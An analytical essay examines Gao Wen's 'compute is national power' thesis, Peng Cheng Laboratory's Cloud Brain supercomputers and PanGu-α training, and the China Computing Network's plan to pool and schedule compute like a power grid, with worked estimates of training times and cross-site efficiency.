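# Gao Wen's "compute is national power" thesis and the China Computing Network

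## What Gao Wen claims

Compute (算力) is the capacity to carry out calculations. AI systems need a great deal of it, both for training and each time someone uses them. A common phrase in China, 算力就是国力 ("compute is national power"), means that a country's ability in AI, and with it much of the country's strength, depends on the computing infrastructure it controls.

People connect the phrase "compute is national power" with Gao Wen (高文), director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. His laboratory runs a series of large AI computing systems called Pengcheng Cloud Brain (鹏城云脑) and leads the China Computing Network (中国算力网, or C2NET), a project to connect computing centres across the country and assign tasks among them. Gao has argued for most of what the phrase implies, but it is much less certain that he coined it or has even used it.

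### Gao and his laboratory

According to the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Gao Wen* (2023), Gao researches computer vision, pattern recognition and multimedia, has written textbooks on video coding, and leads the group that drafts China's audio and video coding standards. He is also a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Informa's *Wen Gao*, a speaker profile for a Shanghai industry conference in June 2026, describes him as the laboratory's founding director and a sitting deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He therefore writes about compute both as an engineer who runs large machines and as the head of an institution that benefits when the state pays for more of them.

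The laboratory has high official standing. 求是网's *中国算力，到底什么水平？* (2026) ("What level is China's compute really at?"), a video interview with Gao from the website of the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, calls it a national laboratory. In July 2026 its Cloud Brain won a first prize in the State Science and Technology Progress Award, as 陈 (2026) reported in *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖*. The profiles of Gao do not name the laboratory's funders, but his slides, which contain no budget, suggest backing from the central government and perhaps from the city of Shenzhen. Gao (2020), in *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*, lists the second machine in the series, Cloud Brain II, as a major science facility of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's planning agency. The same slide lists support for AI applications in Shenzhen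 as a second purpose.

The laboratory is a partner of Huawei and is on the US entity list, according to the newsletter Sinocism's introduction to its English translation of Gao's essay *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. American firms need a licence to export controlled technology to organisations on that list.

### How to read a compute figure

Engineers usually measure compute in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A TFLOPS is a trillion (10^12) operations per second, a PFLOPS is a quadrillion (10^15), and an EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18), so 1,000 PFLOPS make 1 EFLOPS. A modern AI chip runs at hundreds of TFLOPS.

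These figures mean little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP32 uses 32 and FP64 uses 64. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 TFLOPS at FP16, sixteen times its 19.5 TFLOPS at FP64. Many scientific simulations need FP64 because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can usually be trained at FP16 or lower precision.

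Gao's slides count 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 chips in Cloud Brain II and put each at 256 TFLOPS at half precision (FP16). That makes about 1.05 EFLOPS in total, which matches the "1E" on the same slide. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine (灵晟) took first place on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest machines in June 2026, and 经济日报's *中国超算再登顶意味什么* (2026) ("What does it mean that a Chinese supercomputer is top again?") gives its speed as 2.198 EFLOPS. This figure isn't directly comparable with Cloud Brain II's, though it is about twice as large, because it is a sustained result at FP64, a different kind of work.

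AI hardware makers now quote still lower precisions. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, describes a Huawei machine of 1,024 newer chips that offers 1 EFLOPS at FP8 and 2 EFLOPS at FP4. A government that added up such machines could double its total by counting at FP4 instead of FP8. Using compute as a measure of national power therefore requires fixing the precision first.

### Where the phrase comes from

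Searches of Chinese web pages and news found no text or speech in which Gao uses the words 算力就是国力 ("compute is national power"), so there is no dated first use to quote. The searches were not exhaustive, and he may well have said it in a talk. His long essay on AI policy, which the *People's Daily* printed on 24 February 2025, does not contain the phrase.

The slogan seems to be attributed to Gao partly because it fairly summarizes several things he has said, and partly because it appears near his remarks in the press. For example, *中國「六張網」系列｜AI算力需求強勁 亟需打通分布式資源統一調度 加速實現算力普惠* (2026), a report on 香港文匯網, the website of the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po, opens with the reporter's own words, 數字時代，算力即國力 ("in the digital age, compute is national power"). Gao appears some paragraphs later, explaining what the China Computing Network is for, and a reader in a hurry could easily credit him with the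 opening line.

Others use the slogan without mentioning Gao. One example is *算力也是国力* ("Compute is also national power"), a commentary from 上游新闻 in Chongqing, dated 17 September 2026, which praises the movement of data centres to western China. The word 也 ("also") makes compute one source of national power among several, whereas 就是 and 即 equate compute with national power.

The underlying idea is older than any of these texts. In November 2022 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, which tracks compute in China and abroad. A few months later 中国日报网's *加快算力建设 推动经济高质量发展 Country striving to build up computing muscle* (2023) compared compute with irrigation in the agricultural age and electricity in the industrial age, and called it a new focus of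 technological competition. Gao's essay appeared about two years later. He is a prominent exponent of the view, and his work has produced a machine and a network, but there is no good evidence that he originated the idea.

### The argument in four premises

The slogan is too short to test as it stands. Spelled out, the argument behind it has four parts, and the last of them is really a conclusion from the rest:

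1. AI strength is now a core part of national strength.
2. AI strength depends on large computing systems that the country itself controls.
3. Scattered computing capacity can be pooled and supplied to users like electricity.
4. So the capacity that a country builds and connects is a measure of its power.

Gao's clearest statement on AI and national strength is in the *People's Daily* essay. He writes that technological strength is the core element in measuring a country's overall power (综合国力, which contains the 国力 of the slogan). He then calls AI a strategic high ground in the competition between great powers and adds that whoever takes the lead in it will have more say internationally. He also describes an economic route, in which AI raises manufacturing productivity and creates new industries. He offers little evidence for these links. The essay belongs to a series on the study of Xi Jinping's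 thought and starts from Xi's remarks on AI, so its purpose is to explain a policy. It is therefore better evidence of what Gao is willing to defend in public than of whether he is right.

The full Chinese text of the essay discusses compute at some length and calls it one of the three core elements of AI development. The Beijing Institute of Technology reprinted this text in *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a study guide for staff and students. In Gao's account, compute is the basis for training and running models and the key to getting value out of data. He expects advanced AI compute to become an increasingly important support for winning the initiative in global technological competition. One of the essay's six closing recommendations is to speed up a national integrated computing network.

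Gao ties technology to national power and compute to AI, but no sentence ties compute directly to national power. The slogan equates the two and leaves out the steps between them.

Gao's slides are the most direct source on the need for large machines under national control. They describe Cloud Brain II as "must-have infrastructure" for the move to intelligent systems, because compute has to be strong enough to train large models. This is an engineering argument, and it would apply equally to a machine owned by a foreign company. Gao argues for national control separately in the essay, where he calls for the core technologies of AI to be held firmly in Chinese hands, for domestic substitutes in AI chips, and for a gradual rise in the share of domestic hardware in computing centres. He has since spoken of compute sovereignty (算力主权), which, according to Wen Wei Po, he judges by territory, service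 provider and chip. Supply is a practical concern for an institution on the US entity list.

Gao's slides describe Cloud Brain II as using "self-designed chips" in the English text, but only "specially designed" ones (特别设计的芯片) in the Chinese beside it. The chips are Huawei's, so the platform gives control only in the sense that the supplier is Chinese, and the laboratory still depends on that supplier.

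Gao compares compute with electricity in several statements, making separate claims about its importance and its delivery. In the essay, he ranks compute with electricity and water works as a key productive force. In Wen Wei Po, he sets the China Computing Network the goal of letting users draw on compute as conveniently as they use electricity (像用電一樣方便地使用算力). This requires centres with different chips and owners to work as one supply, with software assigning each task to a centre. The claim about importance doesn't support the claim about delivery, because compute could be as important as electricity and still be much harder to transmit.

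No text by Gao has turned up that draws the conclusion that capacity measures power. His closest remark, about winning the initiative in technological competition, describes compute as a support. Other writers go further. The Chongqing commentary calls compute an important yardstick of national competitiveness and backs this with a national total of 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16. Wen Wei Po calls compute the essence of great-power competition in the digital age and reports this as an industry consensus, without naming anyone who holds it.

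### Sufficient or necessary

"Compute is national power" has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that compute is sufficient, so a country that builds enough of it will be powerful and the country with the most will be ahead. The weak reading is that compute is necessary, so a country without enough of it cannot be strong in AI, though a country that has enough may still fall short for other reasons.

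Gao's words support the weak reading. He treats compute as one of three elements, so it cannot be sufficient alone, and in his slides he also calls for large amounts of data and open-source models. In the essay he places China in the first tier of AI countries but names compute among the areas where it still faces considerable challenges. Those two judgements would be hard to reconcile if compute alone decided a country's position. He also credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with sharply cutting the cost of training through better algorithms, which means that the same amount of compute can produce different amounts of AI. The *Qiushi* series with him also covers people, in its third episode, 求是网's *算力人才，如何培养？* (2026) ("How to train compute talent?").

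This view also appears in American writing on AI. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reduces AI competition between the United States and China to data, algorithms and computing power.

In his slides, Gao also implies a threshold by asking for *enough* compute to train large models. That threshold rises as models grow, and Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the chip maker Moore Threads, told 杨 that they are growing from hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) towards several trillion. Dong sells chips and so has a strong incentive to stress demand, but such growth would explain why someone who thinks compute is necessary but not sufficient still wants the state to keep building more.

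The weak reading justifies much of what Gao recommends. If AI matters and compute is in short supply, building more of it makes sense even though other things matter too. But the weak reading does not show that capacity measures power. Suppose, as a simplification, that a country's AI strength is limited by whichever is scarcest of compute, data and algorithms. If one country scores 10 for compute, 8 for data and 3 for algorithms, and another scores 4, 8 and 3, both have a strength of 3, although the first has two and a half times the compute. Ranking countries by compute would give the correct order only if compute were the scarcest input in each of them. Gao does not say that it is, even for China, and he lists theoretical innovation and talent alongside compute among the country's weak points.

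## Pengcheng Cloud Brain and the case for owning large machines

The second premise is that AI strength depends on computing systems that are both large and under national control. Peng Cheng Laboratory has spent years building such systems with a Chinese supplier, so its machines are a fair way to test both parts of the premise.

### From 100 to 10,000 PFLOPS

Searches found no detailed account of Cloud Brain I, the first machine, but Cloud Brain II is much better documented. The laboratory and Huawei launched it in November 2019. Its first phase ran at 100 PFLOPS, according to Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*, which consists largely of statements by Huawei executives. Huawei supplied the hardware, an Atlas 900 cluster with its own Ascend AI chips and Kunpeng general-purpose processors. The partners promised 1,000 PFLOPS within a year and met that schedule when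 the full machine entered trial operation in October 2020, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020).

Gao announced Cloud Brain III at a Peking University forum in November 2023. It would use Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chip, reach up to 16,000 PFLOPS and "probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023).

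Three years later, the operators put 10,000 PFLOPS of Cloud Brain III into trial operation in time for a conference in Shenzhen on 15 and 16 October 2026, and construction continues, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). In June, 财联社's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) had reported that the finished machine would have 16,000 PFLOPS. Current capacity is about five eighths of that and ten times that of Cloud Brain II. The comparison with Cloud Brain II assumes the same numerical precision for both machines, but the announcements for Cloud Brain III don't give one.

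### How thousands of chips train one model

In 2021 the laboratory and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model, on Cloud Brain II (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, *PanGu-α*, 2021). The largest version has 207 billion parameters, which take about 750 GB to store, while an AI chip of the time had 30 to 40 GB of memory. Training needs several times that much memory, because the system must also keep the corrections it calculates for every parameter.

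The team therefore split the work in several ways at once. They divided the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers and assigned each stage to one server, with text passing from stage to stage. Inside each server, eight chips shared the arithmetic of every layer and combined their partial results. One complete copy of the model occupied 128 chips, so the team could run 16 copies on 2,048 chips. Each copy trained on different text, and the copies pooled their corrections at every training step.

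All of this depends on the links between chips. They are fastest inside a server, slower between servers in the same rack and slowest between racks, so the team kept the most urgent exchanges on the fastest links. If one link or chip is slow, the others soon have to wait for it. Gao's slides show that much of the engineering in Cloud Brain II went into this problem. The designers upgraded the data links from two 25-gigabit connections to two 100-gigabit ones and widened the upper levels of the network so that all 512 servers could communicate at full speed. The system also depends on storage, which has to supply the training data and save the model regularly in case a chip fails.

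The problem gets worse as machines get larger. Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of 100,000 cards (circuit boards with an AI chip on them) built from ordinary servers, according to 黄 (2026), *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*. Huawei's remedy is the "supernode", a large group of chips linked so tightly that they behave like one computer. Launching the product, Wang said that supernodes of about 4,000 chips let a cluster use 2.75 times as much of its rated speed, a figure that comes from a Huawei simulation. Lenovo's Zhou Tao claimed a more modest efficiency gain of over 30% for his company's version in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Both men are selling hardware, but their figures imply that two clusters with the same PFLOPS rating can differ a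 good deal in useful output.

### What the extra PFLOPS buy

A rough formula converts a PFLOPS rating into a training time. Training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

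For PanGu-α, *N* is 207 billion. Multiplying the training steps by the batch size and text length that Zeng and colleagues list makes *D* about 409 billion, although their table of passes through each dataset adds up to only about 318 billion. With the higher figure, the total is

6 × (207 × 10^9) × (409 × 10^9) ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 operations.

A machine rated at 1,000 PFLOPS performs at most 10^18 operations per second. If it achieves an assumed 40% of that rate, training takes about 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days. At 16,000 PFLOPS and the same 40%, it takes 22 hours.

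The table applies the same method to Pengcheng Mind, the laboratory's later language model, and to an invented model with a trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | At 1,000 PFLOPS | At 16,000 PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 409 billion | 5.1 × 10^23 | 15 days | 22 hours |
| Pengcheng Mind 200B | 201 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 52 days | 3.3 days |
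| Invented example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9.5 years | 7 months |

The larger machine saves two weeks on a model like PanGu-α, which is convenient but hardly decisive. But only the larger machine makes the invented model feasible to train. Even the 10,000 PFLOPS now in trial operation would need most of a year. This is the best support for Gao's view that there has to be *enough* compute. The amount needed can fall, however, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which sharply cuts the number of operations. Assuming 40% for both machines also overstates the larger one's advantage, because more chips have to exchange more data.

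These times assume that one project gets the whole machine. PanGu-α started on half of Cloud Brain II's chips, and partway through the team cut its share to a quarter to free the rest for other experiments. With a quarter of the chips at 40% utilisation, training would have taken about 37 days.

### The laboratory's models

For PanGu-α, Zeng and colleagues filtered about 80 TB of raw data down to 1.1 TB of Chinese text. They trained versions with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters, and to their knowledge the last of these was the largest Chinese language model yet. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell with size from 19.33 to 17.69 to 15.59, which fits the argument for more compute. But the largest model also trained on ten times as much text as the other two, so its gain didn't come from size alone. All three were still improving when training stopped, and the team called them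 under-trained.

*鹏程·盘古* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022), a later article co-authored by Gao, reported that its method could spread training efficiently over all 4,096 processors in Cloud Brain II.

Pengcheng Mind (鹏城·脑海) builds on PanGu-α. The laboratory (鹏城实验室) lists 201.1 billion parameters for the large version. It describes splitting the work along three dimensions, and multiplying their sizes gives 3,456 Ascend chips. It later reported that the model had been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, more than three times PanGu-α's total. The laboratory stresses that it used Chinese hardware and software throughout.

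The newest model that appears from its name to belong to this line, thu-pacman's *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B*, is much smaller. It has 1.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary, and was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens using a cluster of older Ascend chips. By the formula above, training it took less than a twentieth of the operations that PanGu-α did. Its developers say that it rivals some leading open models of similar size, and they have published its training data. A project like this is useful to researchers and doesn't need 16,000 PFLOPS.

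### Benchmarks and a state award

The most relevant test of Cloud Brain II is MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a standard model. Gao presented results from June 2021 for systems of equal size. With 1,024 chips, Cloud Brain II trained an image classifier in 0.65 minutes, compared with 0.58 for Nvidia's A100. The A100's rated speed is 22% higher, so the Ascend chips in Cloud Brain II achieved slightly more of their rated speed. Cloud Brain II also trained a language model in 2.69 minutes, the fastest time among systems of about 256 chips. These are good results for a new domestic chip, though the models were tiny by today's standards.

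The laboratory's better-known victories are in the IO500, which measures storage. Cloud Brain II took first place in November 2020 with a score of 7,044. In June 2026 Cloud Brain III took first place with 603,335, or 2.8 times the previous record, according to Huawei (2026), which made the storage. The score is the square root of the product of two speeds, one for moving data and one for handling file records. A cluster needs good storage, but the score does not measure AI training, and a cluster with the best storage could still train models slowly.

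Cloud Brain III leads the ranking's full list and its research list, which tests how far a storage system can be pushed. But storage from the Chinese computer maker Sugon leads the two separate 2026 lists for production systems, according to 凤凰网科技's *从WAIC“镇馆之宝”，看国产算力“全精度十万卡时代”* (2026).

陈 reported that the project won a state science award, but the state also backed the project, so the award is weak evidence that such machines make a country strong in AI.

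### Did the machines produce leading models?

Skeptics of the case for large public machines can point out that China's leading language models came from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. PanGu-α was early and large, but neither it nor Pengcheng Mind became a model that the rest of the field had to match. If owning a 1,000-PFLOPS machine mattered most, the laboratory should have done better with its head start.

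Supporters can reply that the laboratory had other jobs, such as proving that domestic chips could train a large model, as it did with PanGu-α in 2021. Huawei now counts more than 40 models trained from scratch on Ascend chips with its own software, according to 黄. The laboratory's early work probably helped, though Huawei had its own reasons to develop the chips and might have found another first customer.

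The other job was to serve researchers. Gao's slides describe a software competition that used more than 80 PFLOPS of Cloud Brain II and had places for over 5,000 contestants, as well as events where developers adapted more than 70 existing models to MindSpore, Huawei's software for building AI models. This work matters because a chip is of little use without software that people know how to run on it.

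The reply is a reasonable defence of the laboratory, but accepting it means giving up part of the premise. If the machines' main products were experience, software and access, national AI strength also depends on what companies and researchers do with those products afterwards. The objection shows that a national laboratory need not own large clusters, but not that compute is unimportant, since the companies needed such clusters too.

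### Sugon's larger clusters

Cloud Brain III no longer stands out for its size, even within China. In April 2026 Sugon opened a cluster of 60,000 accelerator cards in Zhengzhou, mainly for scientific uses of AI (Ma, 2026, *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*). By July the company had completed the Dawning 8000, a system of 100,000 cards, at the same site.

A direct comparison is difficult because Sugon reports the number of cards and the laboratory reports PFLOPS. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) describes a Shenzhen cluster of about 10,000 Chinese cards rated at 11,000 PFLOPS. Using that ratio as a rough guide, the finished Cloud Brain III would have about 15,000 cards and Sugon's system six or seven times as many, though Sugon's cards may be slower or faster.

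Adding more cards doesn't bring a proportional gain in performance. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told 杨洁 (2026, *探访国家超算互联网核心节点*) that going from 10,000 cards to 100,000 is not simply a matter of multiplying by ten, because a weakness in any one part reduces performance.

赵 (2026), in *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号*, reports that the new machine was fully loaded within its first week and handles more than 150,000 jobs on an average day. That is good evidence of a shortage of compute. But with so many jobs a day, most must be small, and the largest uses that 赵 mentions are on the scale of 10,000 cards. Much of the demand is therefore for a share of a big machine rather than for training one enormous model, and Cloud Brain III could meet a good deal of that demand.

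### What national control is worth

The case for ownership is stronger than the models' record suggests, because the laboratory can no longer count on American suppliers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added the laboratory to the list on 6 January 2025. Suppliers need a licence to provide it with any item covered by US export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The bureau accuses seven Chinese institutions, including the laboratory, of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support military modernisation. It also links the group to hypersonic weapons research and other military work, without specifying what each institution did.

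The laboratory chose Huawei before the listing, so the listing can't be the reason. The two had worked together since 2019, and Gao announced the chips for Cloud Brain III fourteen months before the rule took effect. Broader US export controls had already given Chinese institutions a reason to look for domestic chips. The early choice turned out to be useful, because the laboratory had years of experience with Ascend hardware by the time the US government listed it. A laboratory that had relied on renting American chips would have been much worse off. But Peng Cheng Laboratory now has less room to bargain with Huawei, or to switch to an American chip if Huawei's fall behind.

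## The China Computing Network and the comparison with a power grid

Few organisations in China can buy a machine like Cloud Brain III, and many need only a small part of one. The third premise is that they can instead draw on computing power pooled from centres across the country and delivered like electricity. Peng Cheng Laboratory leads the China Computing Network (C2NET), which is meant to create this shared supply.

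### One network among several

*中国算力网* ("China Computing Network"), published in the China Computer Federation's journal in June 2026, defines C2NET as infrastructure that connects computing centres at high speed and schedules tasks among them as a single system. It should link different types of chips across the country and offer the whole of society one affordable service. The English abstract describes the vision as "integrating computing power like a power grid, operating it like the internet".

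Several other Chinese programmes have similar names, and it is easy to credit one with the achievements of another.

| Name | What it is | Who leads or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| C2NET | A project to connect computing centres and assign tasks among them | Peng Cheng Laboratory |
| National integrated computing network | The state programme for coordinating compute nationwide, of which C2NET is one part | National Data Administration |
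| East Data, West Computing | The 2022 programme on where to build data centres, with eight hubs and ten clusters | Central government |
| National supercomputing internet | A separate service for sharing supercomputers and AI clusters | Sugon runs the core node in Zhengzhou |
| CENI | An optical test network that links 40 cities | A team under the network engineer Liu Yunjie |

These efforts overlap. Sugon's Zhengzhou cluster is the core node of the national supercomputing network, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026), and also feeds the national scheduling system. In *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026), 中国信通院, the think tank that published the 2022 compute index, lists C2NET alongside the supercomputing internet, the telecoms carriers' schemes and local platforms. The report compares them to a set of local networks, some divided by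 industry and some by region. Users still struggle to find compute, move work to it and use it well.

The first phase of C2NET went online in 2022 and connected more than 20 centres of different types, according to Wen Wei Po. A Hong Kong node followed in December 2023 so that scientists there could use mainland compute. In March 2024 the laboratory founded a World Computing Network Alliance in Shenzhen with two Hong Kong universities, the three state carriers, Huawei and ZTE. Searches found no figure for how many tasks C2NET has moved between centres, which would be a better measure of a network than the number of centres and partners.

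### One task from submission to bill

The most detailed public description of how such a network handles a task is a 2025 white paper from another institution, Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* sets out a design for training AI models across several centres and tests it. A typical customer would be a company that wants to adapt an open model to its own data, which might need a few dozen chips for three days.

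The company submits its model, the number of chips it wants and its training settings. Software works out the chips, storage and bandwidth the job needs, and rules out the centres that fall short on any of them. A centre's total PFLOPS is too crude a measure for this. Links are fastest inside a server, so the scheduler needs data on how many servers each centre has free and which chips they contain.

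The user picks one of the remaining plans. The platform prepares a software package for the chosen chips, sends the data and code to the centre and puts the job in its queue. When the job runs, the platform meters the chips it uses and works out the bill.

A job that runs on two owners' chips is harder to start. Each owner's queue follows its own rules, so the chips reserved for one half of the job may sit idle while the other half waits. Purple Mountain's solution is a coordinator that keeps the queues in the same order, but this requires every owner to let an outsider see and rearrange its queue, which competing companies may be reluctant to allow.

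Free capacity can also disappear while a user is deciding. In one of the white paper's tests, a job needed 24 chips and no single centre had enough free. The system offered to split the job between two centres, but the testers let another user take some of the chips before the first user confirmed. The job did not start until the system evicted lower-priority work.

Some of these steps already work. Platforms can find centres, and running a job on a remote machine is ordinary cloud computing. Matching still involves people, at least in some places. Xinhua's *织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展* (2026) describes staff finding compute for a technology company's urgent training job at a data centre near Chengdu that belongs to C2NET's western platform. The site has put about 10,000 PFLOPS on the platform. Purple Mountain Laboratories regard most of today's "scheduling platforms" as online marketplaces that publish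 prices and broker deals but cannot schedule anything.

Automatic placement across owners, chip types and regions is at an earlier stage. In August 2025 the white paper reported no known precedent for it anywhere in the world. *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, a government list of computing projects open to applicants, includes developing a system to manage different types of chips across regions. Even Shanghai was still recruiting its first suppliers in June 2026. The city's data and telecoms authorities (2026) asked suppliers to report what compute they had and let a municipal platform schedule it.

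### What the monitoring platform covers

The laboratory's most visible result is a monitoring system in Shenzhen that shows the status of computing centres nationwide. In June 2026 it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS of intelligent compute, about 72% of the national total, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). This is consistent with the national total of 1.88 million PFLOPS that 环球网 gives for the end of March. Xinhua put the share at about 70% in July, and searches found no later official figure.

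A network that can monitor a centre can't necessarily schedule work on it. In Purple Mountain's design, a centre has to provide user accounts, monitoring, scheduling and metering before it properly joins a network. The 72% refers only to monitoring. A platform can detect 1,000 idle chips in a company's cluster and still have no right to use them, no software that runs on them and no agreed price.

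Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work with partners on the network, told People's Daily that monitoring serves as the network's eyes and is a prerequisite for scheduling. In the same article, Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, said the open questions are how to schedule compute, whether the country needs a single scheduling authority, and how to share the proceeds. Searches found no national figure for schedulable compute. The 10,000 PFLOPS near Chengdu equals 0.7% of the monitored total, but that is one site, and other centres may offer more.

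### Gao's timetable

Gao set out three stages for C2NET at a forum in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. China Daily's *Computing power highlighted as new-generation infrastructure in AI era* (2026) lists his laboratory among the forum's organisers. The fullest account of his remarks is a machine-translated news item on the trading platform Webull.

The network is now collecting resources, a stage Gao considers 70% complete because 70% of the country's compute appears in a single database. The laboratory updates this database in real time and supplies it to the National Data Administration. The next stage is joint computing for closed groups, such as within one manufacturer or among friendly companies, which Gao expects to take about five years. The network will open to the public only when joint computing has matured and billing and management are in place. He said this would not happen in three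 to five years and might take ten or twenty.

DoNews's shorter summary, *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (2026), places intelligent scheduling in the five-year middle stage and the goal of using compute like electricity in the last stage. On that timetable, a public supply would arrive between about 2036 and 2046. Even Gao, the comparison's best-known advocate, treats such a supply as a long-term aim. The third premise is therefore a forecast, and it can't yet support any claim about the power China gets from its connected compute today.

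### Electricity and compute

A kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station generated it, but an hour on one chip can't simply replace an hour on another. A program for Huawei's Ascend chips usually needs changes before it will run on Nvidia's, and a model that fits into one chip's memory may not fit into another's. The user's data may also be too large or too sensitive to send. Purple Mountain Laboratories report that many companies avoid renting from public clouds because their data can't leave the premises, the network is too slow, or they don't trust the provider.

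Also, unlike a power grid, which delivers electricity to the customer, a computing network carries the customer's data and task to the machine and brings back the result, as People's Daily points out. In China Securities Journal's *算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026), Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, called matching jobs to machines a very complex optimisation problem. He said that the distance between data and compute matters and that a single workflow can need different chips and storage at different stages.

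The comparison works much better for small, independent requests. A radiologist at a hospital in Jingzhou uploads CT images and receives a preliminary assessment in less than ten seconds, according to People's Daily. The eight national hubs can reach one another within about 20 milliseconds, 环球网 reports, so distance would add almost nothing to that wait. It hardly matters which hub does the work, as long as each has a copy of the model.

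Compute has an advantage over electricity because many computing jobs can wait. A grid operator has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, but a scheduler can hold a film-rendering job until night.

Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, told Wen Wei Po that the comparison understates the value of compute. He argued that electricity is gone once used, but training leaves behind a model that people can use again. That is true of training, but much less so of the compute that answers everyday queries. He also said that each new node raises the whole network's capacity more than proportionally, but he offered no measurements. In the published tests of training across sites, two linked centres produce slightly less than the sum of what each produces alone.

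### Why training is hard to spread out

Training one large model in two places is the most demanding case, because the centres must keep exchanging results. Suppose that each centre holds a full copy of a model with 100 billion parameters and that, as with PanGu-α, the copies pool their updates after every step. At two bytes per parameter, an update comes to 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. On a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), sending it takes

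1,600 ÷ 100 = 16 seconds.

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so it crosses 2,000 km in

2,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.01 seconds.

Distance is therefore a minor problem in this example. Nearly all the delay comes from sending so much data over the link, and two centres in the same city would also need 16 seconds with a link of the same capacity.

A rate of 100 Gbit/s over long distances is realistic. According to China Daily, Liu's team used CENI to send 72 TB of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, which is exactly that rate. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) repeats Liu's statement that the transfer would have taken 699 days over the regular internet. That implies a connection of less than 10 Mbit/s, slower than many home broadband lines, so the comparison overstates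 CENI's advantage.

Exchanging updates less often lets the chips spend more of their time calculating. If each step takes 10 seconds of calculation and ends with a 16-second exchange, the chips calculate for only 38% of the time. With an exchange every ten steps the share rises to 86%, and with one every hundred steps it reaches 98%. But the copies drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different text. Merging them may undo some of the progress, so the model may learn less from the same amount of calculation. Researchers are still working on such methods. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for training asynchronously across different kinds of clusters, so that a fast cluster need not wait for a slow one.

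### Liu Yunjie's 98%

Liu, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, makes the boldest case for long-distance training. In *发展中国的“算力高铁”* ("Develop China's 'high-speed rail for compute'"), published in *Qiushi* in October 2026, he argues that China can't copy a Western model led by chips, because its best chips still lag behind and foreign governments restrict its chip supply. He says it should instead make up the shortfall with networks that join scattered centres into one supercomputer. His main evidence is a test in which training across 2,000 km was 98% as efficient as training on a single cluster.

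Gao also argues that ordinary networks are inadequate because they lose too many data packets. In experiments he cites, transfer efficiency halved when packet loss exceeded 0.5% and fell almost to zero when it exceeded 1%. He proposes a "deterministic" network, which reserves capacity so that data arrives on schedule. He says it loses less than one packet in a million.

The article does not give the size of the model, the number or type of chips, or the speed of the link. Gizmodo reported that Liu had already used the 98% figure when CENI launched in December 2025, again without those details. The figure probably comes from his laboratory's white paper, which reports 97.95% for two centres in Qingyang and Hangzhou connected by 2,000 km of fibre.

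That test used a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20 chips. The team put some of the model's layers in one centre and the rest in the other, so only intermediate results had to cross the country. If the model had the usual width for its type (4,096 numbers per token), each step sent about 4 GB in each direction, a fiftieth of the 200 GB in the example above. The results varied widely with the conditions.

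| Conditions | Seconds per step | Speed compared with one centre |
|---|---|---|
| One centre | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two centres | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two centres, with competing traffic | 171.1 | 35% |
| The same, with reserved capacity | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two centres, link limited to 0.4 Gbit/s | 185.3 | 33% |
| Two centres, sending data while calculating | 64.4 | 94% |
| One centre, larger batch | 210.4 | 100% |
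| Two centres, larger batch | 214.8 | 98% |

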